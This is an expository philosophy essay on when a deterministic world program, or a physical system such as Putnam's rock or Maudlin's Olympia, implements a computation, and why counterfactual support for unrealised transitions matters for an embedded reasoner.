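# Counterfactual Support for Computations Inside Deterministic World Hypotheses

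## Deterministic world programs and the question of what they run

In the mathematical sense, a computation is an abstract set of rules for getting from one state to the next. When a physical device such as a pocket calculator adds two numbers, philosophers say that it *implements*, or runs, a computation, but they disagree about what that takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* introduces the difficulty with a customer who pays for a computer and gets an ordinary rock. The customer should want the money back, so a computer must have something that the rock lacks, but it is hard to state what. Being easy to simulate isn't enough, because people write programs that simulate rivers and planetary systems, and it doesn't follow that those are computers.

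On many accounts, which computation a system runs depends partly on its counterfactual support, meaning the facts about what it would have done from other states. These accounts say that a calculator runs addition partly because it would have given the right sum for numbers that nobody typed in. This idea works fairly well for calculators, but it is harder to apply when someone describes a whole world as a deterministic program, which goes through only one sequence of states.

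### Worlds as programs

A *world program* is a deterministic program, together with its starting state, proposed as a complete hypothesis about the world. Its *transition rule* is the function that takes any possible state to the next one. Applying the rule repeatedly from the starting state produces a single sequence of states, the program's *history*. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives Newtonian mechanics as an example of a deterministic theory, since its laws determine the planets' positions over time from their positions and velocities at one moment. The transition rule also covers many states that never occur in the history. Newton's laws, for example, apply to almost any arrangement of planets, but the solar system passes through only one series of arrangements.

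Hutter even guesses at the size of a program for our own physics. The standard model of particle physics plus gravity might take ten pages of code, about 20,000 bytes, and the shortest version perhaps a tenth of that. (These are rule-of-thumb numbers, and Hutter presents them that way.)

Many world programs will fit any given set of observations, so a reasoner needs a way to weigh them. The best-known proposal goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964, and *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes it in a simple form. The reasoner picks a universal machine, which can run any program, and gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. After each observation, the reasoner discards every program that printed something else at that point. The probability it assigns to the next bit being 1 is the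 share of the remaining weight held by programs that print a 1 next. A program ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1024 of the rival's weight, and that ratio stays the same as long as both keep matching the observations.

Nobody can carry this procedure out. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short argument, originally Hilary Putnam's, that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable sequence. Given any such method, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the method gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the method is, and the method's predictions never converge on it. The weighting is also not fully objective, because it depends on the choice of universal machine, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Sterkenburg notes that switching machines can change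 the probability of a given sequence by any ratio. A better weighting would not remove the problem below, which already arises for a reasoner who is considering just one world program.

### A reasoner inside its own hypothesis

Solomonoff's predictor sits outside the world it predicts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how much this assumption simplifies reasoning by contrasting two characters. Alexei, the kind of reasoner most of the theory is about, is playing a video game. He presses buttons, watches a screen, and can hold the entire game in his head without having to think about himself. Emmy is an *embedded reasoner* who lives in the world she is trying to understand, is smaller than it, and is made of the same sort of parts.

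AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Hutter, combines Solomonoff's weighting with a choice of actions and assumes a clean split between agent and environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how this split fails when an environment itself contains an agent running AIXI, since such an environment falls outside the class that AIXI considers. Soares identifies a similar problem for a more limited predictor, which considers only worlds that need at most t steps of computation per turn. Running through all of these worlds takes the predictor more than t steps per turn, so it excludes any world that contains it and assigns zero probability to its own existence.

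Even if Emmy got past these problems of size and had the right world program, she would still have to ask whether it runs *her*, and if so, where.

Emmy needs to know what a world program runs partly so that she can use evidence. Since she exists, she should be able to rule out any world program that runs nothing like her. According to Soares, this would rule out almost all of them, because any given algorithm is missing from almost all Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer). She also needs to know what world programs run so that she can make decisions. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai treats the reasoner as source code, S, that must decide what to output on an input X. The most immediate consequence of returning Y instead of Z is that every program that calls S as a subroutine on X receives Y. Emmy can use this only if she can tell which world programs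 call S.

A world program written in terms of particles has positions, fields and a rule for updating them, but no line that reads "call S". Some of those particles make up a brain or a computer, but nothing in the physical description marks them as different from the particles in the table underneath.

Hutter addresses a closely related problem. Writing the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, one after another, produces a string that contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. A program that prints this string is very short, but it is useless as a theory of everything unless we also specify where in the string to look. Hutter therefore pairs each world program q with a second program s, which extracts the observer's data from the history, and picks the pair with the smallest total length among those that reproduce the observations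 so far. In an ordinary universe, s adds little length. Hutter estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 more for the Earth among the planets, and 33 for one person among seven billion.

But s only locates a stream of data, and Emmy is looking for the process that does her reasoning. Hutter uses a video camera to stand in for the observer, and the camera records the same pictures whether or not anything nearby is thinking about them. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* describes the same gap in the best available theories of induction, which give a reasoner no way to treat its own thinking as something that happens in the world. Demski and Garrabrant mention one possible fix, a separate "bridging hypothesis" that connects what the reasoner knows by introspection to what the universe is like, but they are unsure that it is the right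 structure. Soares lists the underlying question, what it means for a Turing machine to "embed" an algorithm, as open.

### Automata, mappings and "would have"

The question requires a precise definition of what the world is supposed to run. A *finite-state automaton* is a machine with a finite number of possible states and a table that gives the next state for each. If the automaton also has inputs and outputs, the table gives a next state and an output for each pair of current input and current state. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) uses both kinds. The operation NOT, which flips a bit, is about the smallest example with an input. It needs only one internal state, and its table has two lines, which map input 0 to output 1 and input 1 to output 0.

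To connect an automaton to a physical system, one needs a *mapping* from the system's physical states to the automaton's formal states. In a computer chip, for instance, high voltages might map to 1 and low voltages to 0. Mappings are easy to find, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 map to 0, and T+1 and T+3 map to 1, the rock's states match those of an automaton that goes through 0, 1, 0, 1. On the most permissive view, the simple mapping account, this match is enough for the rock to run the automaton.

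Most people will feel cheated by this. One reason is that the sun caused the step from T to T+1. If the same rock were at temperature T in the evening, it might well cool down instead.

That complaint relies on a *counterfactual conditional*, a statement of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses a well-known pair to show how such statements differ from "if" statements about what actually happened. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows.

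Counterfactuals also depend on unstated background facts. It seems true that a match left in its box would have lit if someone had struck it, but only given oxygen, a dry match head and not too much wind. One cannot hold all the other actual facts fixed, because one of them is that the match did not light. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out how hard it is to specify which facts to keep without using further counterfactuals. People mostly agree on which facts to keep for a match, but it is less clear what they would be agreeing about for a world program, since its starting state and transition rule together fix everything that happens.

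### Three worlds with one history

The difficulty is easier to see in some very small worlds. Each prints two bits, o and m, and starts at (0,0). The computation to look for is NOT, with o as the input and m one step later as the output.

| World | What happens at each step | What it prints |
|---|---|---|
| Rule world | Sets m := 1 − o and leaves o alone | (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) |
| List world | Copies the next pair from a stored list | (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) |
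| Constant world | Sets m := 1 and leaves o alone | (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) |

The list world must also store its list and its place in the list, but neither appears in its output. In all three worlds, m's initial 0 is just a starting value. After that, m is 1 at every step, which is what NOT gives for an input of 0.

The mapping is as simple as possible, with 0 standing for 0 and 1 for 1 throughout. So anything suspicious here does not come from the kind of creative labelling used to interpret a warm rock as an automaton.

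The rule world is the obvious candidate for computing NOT, because its instruction is NOT written as arithmetic. But o never changes, so the rule world only ever evaluates 1 − 0, and the constant world produces the same bits in the same order with fewer steps. Disqualifying the list world because it never reads o would also count against the constant world, which doesn't read o when it sets m, and neither ever gives a wrong answer. Someone who cares only about what happens could say that all three compute NOT, while someone stricter could say that none do, because giving a device only one input doesn't show that it computes anything in particular.

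An embedded reasoner can't ignore the question of which programs run NOT. Suppose, unrealistically, that NOT is the reasoner's entire computation and that the three programs are the only hypotheses left. Suppose also that the constant world is 20 bits long, the rule world 22 and the list world 30. These lengths are made up, but they would give Solomonoff weights in the ratio 1024 to 256 to 1. If only the rule world runs NOT, the reasoner should assign a probability of about 20% to its world running NOT. If the constant world runs it too, the probability is 99.9%, and if none of them does, it is zero. Observing for longer won't help, because the three worlds print the same output for as long as the list lasts.

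The reasoner therefore needs a criterion for when a world runs a computation, and the usual criteria depend on more than the printed bits. Chalmers, for instance, requires a "strong conditional", meaning that whenever the system is in a given state, however it got there, it must move to the right successor. For NOT, that includes what would happen to m if o were 1. But o is 0 at every step in all three worlds, and each world has only one history, so that case never occurs.

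## The condition that unrealised transitions must be right

In an appendix to the 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam presented as a theorem the claim that every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings can affect, runs every finite-state automaton without inputs or outputs. If the claim holds and such an automaton describes Emmy's reasoning, then any world containing a rock runs her, and she has nothing to find out. Chalmers proposed the strong conditional in reply to this argument.

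### Putnam's rock

Chalmers illustrates the construction with a two-state automaton and a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The automaton moves from A to B and from B to A, so a seven-step run from A goes ABABABA.

Putnam starts from the premise that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching it. A total state specifies the rock's physical makeup in perfect detail. He divides the time into seven one-minute intervals and defines s1 as the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 as the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Since no total state occurs twice, no two of these sets overlap. He then defines a broader physical state a, which the rock is in whenever its total state is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and a state b, which it is in whenever its total state is in s2, s4 or s6. Over the seven minutes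 the rock goes through abababa, and mapping a to A and b to B turns this into the run of the automaton.

The same recipe works for any inputless automaton. One lists the states the automaton would go through, one per minute, and groups the rock's minutes to match. A more complicated automaton requires a more complicated grouping but no change in the rock's behaviour.

Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that a and b are unnatural states, grouping moments with nothing obvious in common, because it is hard to find an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. It is a misreading to object that Putnam's states change with time. The times only pick out which total states belong to s3. The rock is in s3 if it is in one of those total states, whatever the time.

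### What the mapping leaves out

According to Chalmers, Putnam shows only that the rock's history matches a *trace* of the automaton, the sequence of states the automaton passes through on one run. Anything that runs the automaton from A will go through ABABABA, but the converse doesn't follow. Chalmers finds two gaps in Putnam's argument.

One gap concerns the transitions that did happen. The rock went from a to b at 12:01 under that day's conditions, but if something had buffeted it slightly differently, its total state at 12:01 might have belonged to neither a nor b. Putnam tries to show that being in a causes the move to b by arguing that a mathematically omniscient being could work out the later state from the earlier one. But Putnam also tells this being the conditions at the rock's boundary throughout the later interval. Chalmers considers that cheating, and no more interesting than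 observing that the rock's next state is determined once that same state is specified.

The other gap is that Putnam's mapping doesn't cover transitions that didn't happen. Suppose the automaton's table also contains C → D and D → E. The automaton doesn't enter C during the seven minutes, so the mapping assigns no physical state to C. We could pick some state that the rock never enters and label it C, but we'd have no reason to think that the rock would go from there to anything labelled D.

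Chalmers therefore revises the definition. A physical system runs an inputless automaton over a period if there is a mapping f from its physical states *onto* the automaton's formal states such that, for *every* transition P → Q in the table, being in a physical state p with f(p) = P causes the system to move to a state q with f(q) = Q. "Onto" means that every formal state has a physical counterpart, and "every" covers transitions that never occur. The conditional has to be the strong one because an ordinary "if" would be automatically true of any state the rock never enters, just as "all my yachts are blue" is true of someone without yachts.

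Counterfactuals of this kind are less vague than those about an unstruck match. Putnam had considered a different one, that the rock would not have moved to b if it had not been in a. On the philosopher David Lewis's analysis, such statements depend on which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and Putnam complained that this notion of similarity is even vaguer than the notion we want to explain. Chalmers's conditional doesn't involve similarity. It requires the system to move from p to q in all, or perhaps most, situations where it is in p, however far-fetched. Chalmers compares this to the law of gravity, which wouldn't be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today. The "perhaps most" allows exceptions, presumably because even a good calculator gives wrong answers when hit with a hammer.

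The NOT case therefore requires facts about what happens at o = 1, but it doesn't require working out which possible world with o = 1 is closest to the actual one. The laws of physics supply such facts for a rock, but it is less clear what supplies them for a world program.

A system can meet this condition for the right automaton and still carry out the wrong computation if it starts in the wrong state. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (Mallah, 2007) therefore defines a *run* as an automaton together with a particular starting state and a number of steps. To implement the run, a system must start in a physical state that maps to the right formal state. The physical laws must also guarantee the right transitions from every other starting state in the mapping. So checking whether a system implements even a single episode of Emmy's thinking requires checking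 rows of the table that the episode never uses.

### A clock and a dial

The revised definition defeats Putnam's argument as Putnam gave it, but Chalmers goes on to prove that, under this definition, any system with a clock and a dial still runs every inputless automaton. A *clock* is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states, whatever happens around it. A *dial* is a part with as many settings as we like, which stays wherever someone puts it. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems contain something that will serve as each, and suggests marks on a rock for the dial. The definition would therefore still admit almost every physical system.

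An automaton has five states and the transition table A → B, B → A, C → D, D → E, E → E. Each cell below stands for one physical state of the system, given by a clock reading and a dial setting. The letter in the cell is the formal state we assign to that physical state.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | E | E |

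Suppose the dial is actually at 1. The first row is then the system's real history, and we label it by Putnam's method. State C doesn't appear in that row, so we start a second row with C and write down what follows it. While any formal states are still missing, we start another row with one of them. Each new row adds at least one missing state, so the process eventually ends.

The strong conditional holds everywhere except possibly in the last column. The dial stays put, so each tick of the clock moves the system one cell to the right, whichever row it is in. By construction, the cell to the right of any letter contains that letter's successor. If the system were in a state labelled C, it would therefore move to one labelled D, however it had got there, and the same goes for every other transition. Every formal state also appears somewhere, so the mapping is onto. The last column is a problem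 because nothing guarantees what happens after the final tick. Chalmers deals with this by assuming a clock that never runs out, which he thinks most continuous systems probably contain.

Although nobody touches the dial in the actual history, the system would have gone through C, D and E if the dial had been at 2. This counterfactual is true and the dial is real, but we learn almost nothing about the system from it, because the same clock and dial would have supported any other table equally well. Counterfactual support is therefore not enough to distinguish computers from rocks.

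Chalmers attributes this to the simplicity of automata without inputs. Each state in such an automaton has exactly one successor, so the automaton is just a few chains of states that may merge and that end in loops. A clock and a dial provide enough structure to implement it.

### Inputs, and states with parts

When an automaton takes inputs, one state can have several successors, so the system must produce the right next state and output for every pair of state and input. A clock and a dial can't do this, because the clock goes through the same states whatever the input. For automata with inputs, Putnam claimed only that any system with the right inputs and outputs runs every automaton with those inputs and outputs.

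But Chalmers finds that a system with a dial and an *input memory* can. An input memory is a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs so far, for instance by keeping a list of them. We map each combination of dial setting and list to the state the automaton would be in after those inputs. All the strong conditionals about internal states then hold again, and the outputs are right by assumption.

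This has implausible consequences. One device outputs 0 whatever its input. Another calculates at length whether its input is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and an input memory to the first device, it runs the second device's automaton. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but doesn't see how to avoid it for automata of this kind. Any two people who behave alike would also run the same automata, provided each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

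Chalmers avoids this problem by giving the states parts. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, a state is a list of components, each with a few possible values. The transition table gives every component's next value as a function of the whole list and any input. To run one, a physical system needs a separate region for each component, and it must make the right transitions from every combination of their values. Such an automaton is much harder to run than an ordinary finite-state automaton but no more powerful, since each finite one has a finite-state automaton that can simulate it.

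A clock and a dial can't implement NOT if unrealised transitions must also be right. Suppose the dial represents o, which keeps its value, and the clock represents m, which becomes 1 − o. If the clock starts at 1, it reads 2 after one tick, whatever the dial's setting. That reading would have to mean m = 1 when the dial represents o = 0, and m = 0 when it represents o = 1. It can't mean both, because only the clock's region may determine m. In any system that implements NOT, the region for m has to respond to the region for o, but the clock doesn't respond to anything.

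Chalmers also found a loophole. Each region could store a complete copy of what was in all the regions one step earlier. The contents of any one region would then identify the whole previous state, and we could label them however we like. With three components, the copies triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. Chalmers thinks such a system still shouldn't count as implementing the computation, even though no one will ever encounter one. A further condition might require that each transition have a uniform causal mechanism behind it, or that the parts be causally relevant to one another, but Chalmers leaves the details open.

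Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, shows that a weighing scale and eight weights are enough to exploit the loophole. Each weight is twice as heavy as the one before, so the pointer's position shows exactly which weights are on the scale. The weights stand for an eight-bit number, and we can choose for each one whether its presence means 1 or 0. We then label each pointer position "prime" or "not prime" accordingly. With the right choices, an empty scale "computes" that 17 is prime.

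Mallah's remedy limits what the physical variables behind a component may reveal. They must not reveal the earlier values that determined the component, beyond what its own formal value already reveals, or the current values of the other components. The scale fails because its pointer reveals every weight. Mallah relaxes these rules for some systems with extra structure, such as bits on a grid. Even so, the rules replace the requirement of separate regions, which Mallah considers too closely tied to physics. This helps when applying the definition to world programs, since a program's state may contain nothing that corresponds to space.

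Even a good definition of this kind won't assign exactly one computation to each system. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes a gate that emits 5 to 10 volts if both its inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. It is an AND gate if we count only voltages above 5 as 1, and an OR gate if we count everything above 2.5 as 1. The counterfactuals are right in both cases. Shagrir builds larger automata from gates like this and argues that they are a problem for anyone who thinks running the right automaton is enough to have a mind, because one system could then have two minds. Chalmers accepts that it could. This isn't a problem for Emmy either, because she wants to know whether a world runs her computation, and it can do so even if the same hardware also runs someone else's.

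### Maudlin's Olympia

The condition also has a stranger consequence. Two machines can go through exactly the same motions and yet run different things, because of parts that never move. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, used this against computational theories of consciousness, with an argument that three claims can't all be true:

1. For an experience such as a toothache, there is some program and some tape such that anything that runs the program on that tape has the toothache while it does so.
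2. Nothing has the toothache unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
3. Two systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences over that period, if they have any. Adding an inert object that never interacts with a system therefore makes no difference to them.

A computational theory seems to need the first two claims, and the third looks like common sense. To show that the three conflict, Maudlin asks how little physical activity a machine needs to run the program.

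The construction begins with Klara, an ordinary machine that runs the program and can be as complicated as necessary. Maudlin imagines it as clockwork, with a row of water troughs for a tape. Each trough stores one bit by being full or empty. Maudlin rearranges the troughs to stand side by side in the order Klara visits them when it runs on the tape that produces the toothache. If Klara visits a trough twice, two troughs stand in for it, connected by a pipe that keeps their water levels equal.

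A simple arm can now imitate Klara's work on this tape. It travels from left to right, filling some troughs with a hose and emptying others by knocking out their plugs. It makes the right changes in the right order, but it would do the same on any other tape. Maudlin concludes that the arm on its own computes at most a constant function, so by the second claim it has no toothache.

Maudlin then adds the missing counterfactuals. He puts a float in each trough and chains it to a small block of wood. The block jams the gears of a spare copy of Klara, stopped in the state that Klara would be in at that point of the run. If the water in a trough isn't at the expected level when the arm arrives, the float moves and pulls out the block, the copy of Klara takes over, and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. Olympia does what the program requires whatever is on the tape, so it runs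 the program. On the original tape, however, none of the floats or the copies' gears move.

The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache on the original tape, and the second implies that the arm without the copies of Klara doesn't. But the third implies that either both have a toothache or neither does, because the physical activity is the same in both cases.

Maudlin uses a pinball machine to answer the possible objection that the activity isn't the same because the counterfactuals differ. Removing a few pins that the ball never goes near doesn't change its path or the reasons for it, although it would change the ball's path after some other launch. Smaller changes to Olympia make the same point. Someone could slip a second piece of metal between the motionless gears of each copy, touching nothing, so that the copies would jam if a float released them. Or the chains could rust until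 they would snap if a float pulled on them. At some point during the rusting, Olympia stops running the program, and according to the computational theory the toothache stops too, though nothing in the moving parts has changed.

None of this counts against the strong conditional as a condition for running a program. Maudlin relies on it to say that Olympia runs the program and the arm alone doesn't, and *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* (2018) notes that the argument presupposes it. It isn't very surprising that a rusty chain can make the difference, since whether a smoke alarm works also depends on wiring that may never carry a signal. The problem arises only with the further claim that running the program is enough for an experience, because an experience seems to happen at a definite time and to be complete when it happens.

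Maudlin also tries to extend the argument to intelligence. If the program solves a problem, then Olympia solves it intelligently without the extra pieces of metal and stupidly with them, though its movements are the same. This is less convincing than the toothache example. People often call an answer a lucky guess because the person would have got similar questions wrong, which is a judgement about what would have happened. For Emmy, the argument matters mostly if she wants to use the fact that she has experiences as evidence about her world. She would then need a link between having experiences and running a computation, and Maudlin's argument gives her a reason to doubt that link.

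### Bishop's deleted transitions

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) reaches a similar conclusion by removing unused transitions one at a time. Bishop begins with a machine of Alan Turing's, a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless someone applies a brake. Its table has a row for each position of the brake. If the brake stays off for seven steps, the wheel goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, and the other row is never used. With a fixed input, the branching table reduces to a single sequence of states, which Putnam's method can match with almost anything.

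Bishop imagines a robot, R1, whose program gives it conscious experiences, if any program can. It looks at a red square for the whole period and keeps reporting the colour. A second robot, R2, goes through the same sequence of computational states, but only because someone has applied Putnam's mapping to an open physical system inside it. Someone who thinks that counterfactuals matter will say that only R1 sees red. Bishop then goes through R1's program and, at each branch point, deletes a path that the robot doesn't take with this input. After enough deletions, R1 has no branches left and works like R2. If R1 had an experience of bright red and R2 doesn't, the experience must have changed at some deletion. But each deletion removes only states that the robot never enters, and Bishop finds it implausible that this could affect what it experiences. Bishop concludes that R1 and R2 have the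 same experiences, so if a program can produce experiences, any open system can too.

This would be a weak argument about what the robots *run*. By Chalmers's definition, R1 stops running its original automaton at the first deletion, because the table contains a transition that the robot can no longer make. This is true even if R1 would never have used that transition.

Bishop's deletions produce a robot that goes through a fixed series of states, but not a rock. To get from the robot to a rock, Bishop also assumes that the physical machinery behind the states is irrelevant and that Putnam's mapping is good enough for a single run. Someone could accept every deletion and still reject that mapping, for example because Mallah's rules forbid mappings of that kind.

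Chalmers objected that R2 isn't sensitive to its input and merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replied with a version of R1 whose camera has broken, so that the memory holding the picture contains a red square whatever is in front of the robot. This robot is also insensitive to its surroundings, but its program reads the same data as before, so its experience shouldn't change. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection. The program would still have responded differently if the memory had contained something else, so all its strong conditionals are intact. Chalmers had already made this point about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. They still run an automaton with inputs if we draw the boundary further in, at the optic nerve or the visual cortex.

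Mallah attacks a different assumption. Bishop's argument, like other stories about gradually replacing parts of a brain, assumes that if the person never notices a change in experience, there was none. Mallah imagines removing parts of a brain without replacing them. By extreme luck, or by prediction, the remaining parts keep receiving exactly the signals that the missing ones would have sent. They behave as before, so at no stage can the person make a mental note that anything is wrong. Yet the removals eventually leave only a tiny fragment and then nothing, so the experience must have shrunk along the way. A mind can therefore lose part of its experience without being able to tell.

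This shows that a change can go unnoticed, which blocks any version of Bishop's argument that relies on the robot's steady reports. But it doesn't show that unused transitions matter, because Mallah's thought experiment removes active parts, while Bishop deletes only inactive ones. Someone who accepts Maudlin's third claim will see a large difference between the two. Mallah concludes only that the need to rule out false implementations doesn't refute the computational theory.

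### Does Olympia have to count?

Some replies to Maudlin deny that Olympia computes in the relevant sense. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) proposes that the input must be an active cause of the computation. On the original tape, the water levels don't make the arm do anything, and would have stopped it only if they had been different. A condition like this would also exclude the constant world, which sets m without reading o. But it needs careful wording, since Chalmers worries that causal-relevance conditions will give the wrong result for automata that calculate at length and always output 0. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin misconceives the difference between an algorithm for a function and the actual computations, which also emphasises what happens during the run.

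Others accept that idle parts can matter. Chalmers writes that a wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same states as a person without being a cognitive system, because cognition requires at least the possibility of working in more than one way. This is reasonable for cognition, but for experience it mostly restates the position Maudlin attacks. Chalmers says Maudlin's argument needs a separate treatment. Mallah adds that idle parts still obey dynamical laws, even when the forces on them cancel out, so they have "if-then" properties. However, Olympia's gears would still have such properties after someone had jammed them.

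The disagreement continues. In their survey of objections, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) include the objection that computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness seems not to. They classify it as a challenge to the view that computation determines consciousness, but not as a reason to think digital systems can't be conscious. They also point out that not everyone shares the intuition. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, which includes its inactive elements.

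A third option is to ask for less counterfactual support. Mallah considers a computer with an external monitor that would force it back onto a fixed sequence of states if it deviated. In the actual run it never deviates, so the monitor does nothing. The computer and monitor together have the wrong counterfactuals, but the computer itself is physically the same as a normal one. Mallah excludes the monitor from the mapping and treats its actions as a fixed series of inputs, which leaves an ordinary computer with ordinary counterfactuals.

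Mallah also describes a "derail-able" computation, which proceeds normally for some inputs but halts for others, as when certain states would blow a fuse. This is strictly a different computation from the one without the fuse, but Mallah thinks it may be closely enough related to have the same experience on a run where the fuse doesn't blow. Neither idea lets us count a jammed Olympia as running a relevant computation, though. If we leave the jammed copies of Klara out of the mapping, only the arm remains, and the arm alone computes nothing interesting.

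Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, builds the weaker requirement into the definition of running a program. On Klein's account, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. A system can then run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them, and it doesn't need Olympia's idle machinery. This removes the conflict with Maudlin's third claim, because whether the computation takes place no longer depends on machinery that never moves. However, it also means giving up Chalmers's requirement for every row of the table.

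It is hard to say how far we can weaken the requirement. Mallah warns against weakening it too much, using an example in which one set of switches happens to show the right output for the input on another set. Someone might claim that the switches compute the function because Bob would come by and correct the output if the input were different. But Bob isn't coming, and the same claim could be made about any bits anywhere. Similarly, all three toy worlds would qualify if we required only the correct NOT output for the input 0. This is probably less of a problem for a brain or a real computer, because many of its parts take on different values during a single run, so its actual history already covers much of the table.

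## What a deterministic program settles about states that never occur

The unused rows of the table are the difficult part, because o is never 1 in the toy worlds. Whether there is still a fact about what m would do if o were 1 depends on what we take the hypothesis to be. If a deterministic program fixes only what actually happens, there is no such fact.

On the *history reading*, the hypothesis is just the sequence of states, so two programs with the same history are the same hypothesis. On the *rule reading*, it is the transition rule and a starting state. On the *text reading*, it is the program as written, including any intermediate quantities it computes within a step.

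### The history, the rule and the text

On the history reading, counterfactuals do not refer to anything. *Strong Determinism* (Chen 2022) describes the equivalent situation in physics. A theory is deterministic if any two histories that obey its laws and agree at one time agree at all times. Many histories can obey such a theory, each with its own starting state. A theory is *strongly* deterministic if only one history obeys it. Chen's realistic example is a version of many-worlds quantum mechanics with one law for how states change and another that specifies a unique initial state. A world program has the same two parts. *Laws of Physics* (2023) mentions the physicist James Hartle's suggestion that a physical theory must be strongly deterministic.

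Chen argues that under a strongly deterministic theory, every counterfactual is vacuously true unless it supposes different laws. No history the theory permits makes the "if" part true, so none can be a counterexample. This doesn't help Emmy, because "if o were 1, m would become 0" and "if o were 1, m would become 1" would both be true. All three toy worlds would then run both NOT and a machine that outputs 1 whatever its input. Chen points out that theories explaining causation by counterfactual dependence would have an equally odd consequence, that every event causes every other event.

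People who hear a description of a simple deterministic world, such as a row of dominoes and a bell, can usually work out which dominoes would ring the bell if they fell. In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) reasonably finds it implausible that all these judgements are mistaken or trivial just because the world is deterministic.

In such cases, people use a rule for how dominoes behave, and the rule reading includes one. The rule also gives a value for states that the history never reaches. When o is 1, for example, 1 − o is 0 by arithmetic. The program comes with a starting state, but we can apply the same rule to a different one, so on this reading a world program settles far more than what actually happens.

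The text reading adds facts about what goes on within a step. Suppose we rewrite the constant world's instruction as two lines, u := 1 − o and then m := u + o. This always sets m to 1, so the transition rule for o and m is the same as before. But the program now computes NOT o in the first line and cancels the result in the second. It resembles Chalmers's device that calculates whether its input is prime and outputs 0 either way. The text also settles what m would be if u alone had a different value halfway through a step. The rule for o and m leaves this open, because u doesn't appear in that rule.

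The boundary between the rule and the text depends on what we count as a state and a step. If u is part of the state and each line is a separate step, the facts about u become ordinary facts about the transition rule. Someone looking for Emmy in a world program should therefore want a fairly detailed description of its states, because some of her reasoning may take place in quantities that a coarser one omits.

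The toy worlds differ when we apply their rules to a state with o = 1. In the table, we assume that the list world's stored list stays the same.

| World | Next state after (0,1) | Next state after (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule world | (0,1) | (1,0) |
| List world | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| Constant world | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| Constant world, rewritten with u | (0,1) | (1,1), with u = 0 on the way |

Only the rule world gives m the value that NOT requires for an input of 1. A predictor gets all its data from the middle column, where the worlds agree.

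### Protocols with the same runs

A similar situation arises with communication protocols. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, define a protocol as a rule that gives an agent's possible actions in each state it might be in. Under one of their protocols, the sender sends a message if its clock reads 0 and otherwise does nothing. Under another, it sends a message if it has sent none so far and otherwise does nothing. In both cases the sender sends one message in the first round and then stops, so the two protocols produce the same *runs*, or complete histories of the system. But if the sender had somehow done nothing in the first round, it would send a message in the second round under the message-counting protocol and would never send one under the clock protocol.

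Halpern and Moses say that for most purposes it is arguably fine to ignore differences between programs in states that never occur, because only the runs matter. The differences do matter when a program's instructions depend on what would happen. Suppose a sender wants a receiver to learn a bit, and every message arrives after exactly five rounds. To avoid wasting messages, we might tell the sender to do nothing if it knows that the receiver will eventually get the bit, and otherwise to send it.

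No protocol can follow this instruction. The sender knows its own protocol, so if it is about to send the bit, it knows that the bit will arrive and should do nothing. If it is never going to send the bit, it knows that the bit won't arrive and should send it. Halpern and Moses admit that this instruction was in a draft of their textbook for several months before they noticed the problem. Having the sender check "if I do nothing now, the bit will arrive" as an ordinary "if" statement doesn't help, because a sender that is about to send the bit knows that the first half is false, which makes the statement automatically true.

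They solve this by asking whether the bit *would* still arrive if the sender did nothing this round. They consider every run that some protocol could produce in the same setting, including runs that the sender's actual protocol rules out. From these, they select the runs that match the actual one up to now, in which the sender does nothing this round and everyone follows the actual protocol afterwards. The protocol therefore also specifies what happens after a departure from it. With this test, the sender sends exactly one message in the five-round setting.

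A drawback of the larger set of runs is that agents no longer *know* which protocol they are following. Halpern and Moses address this by ranking the runs. The protocol's own runs get rank 0, all others get a higher rank, and an agent believes whatever holds in the lowest-ranked runs that fit its observations. So an agent can believe that it will never deviate from the protocol and still reason about what would happen if it did.

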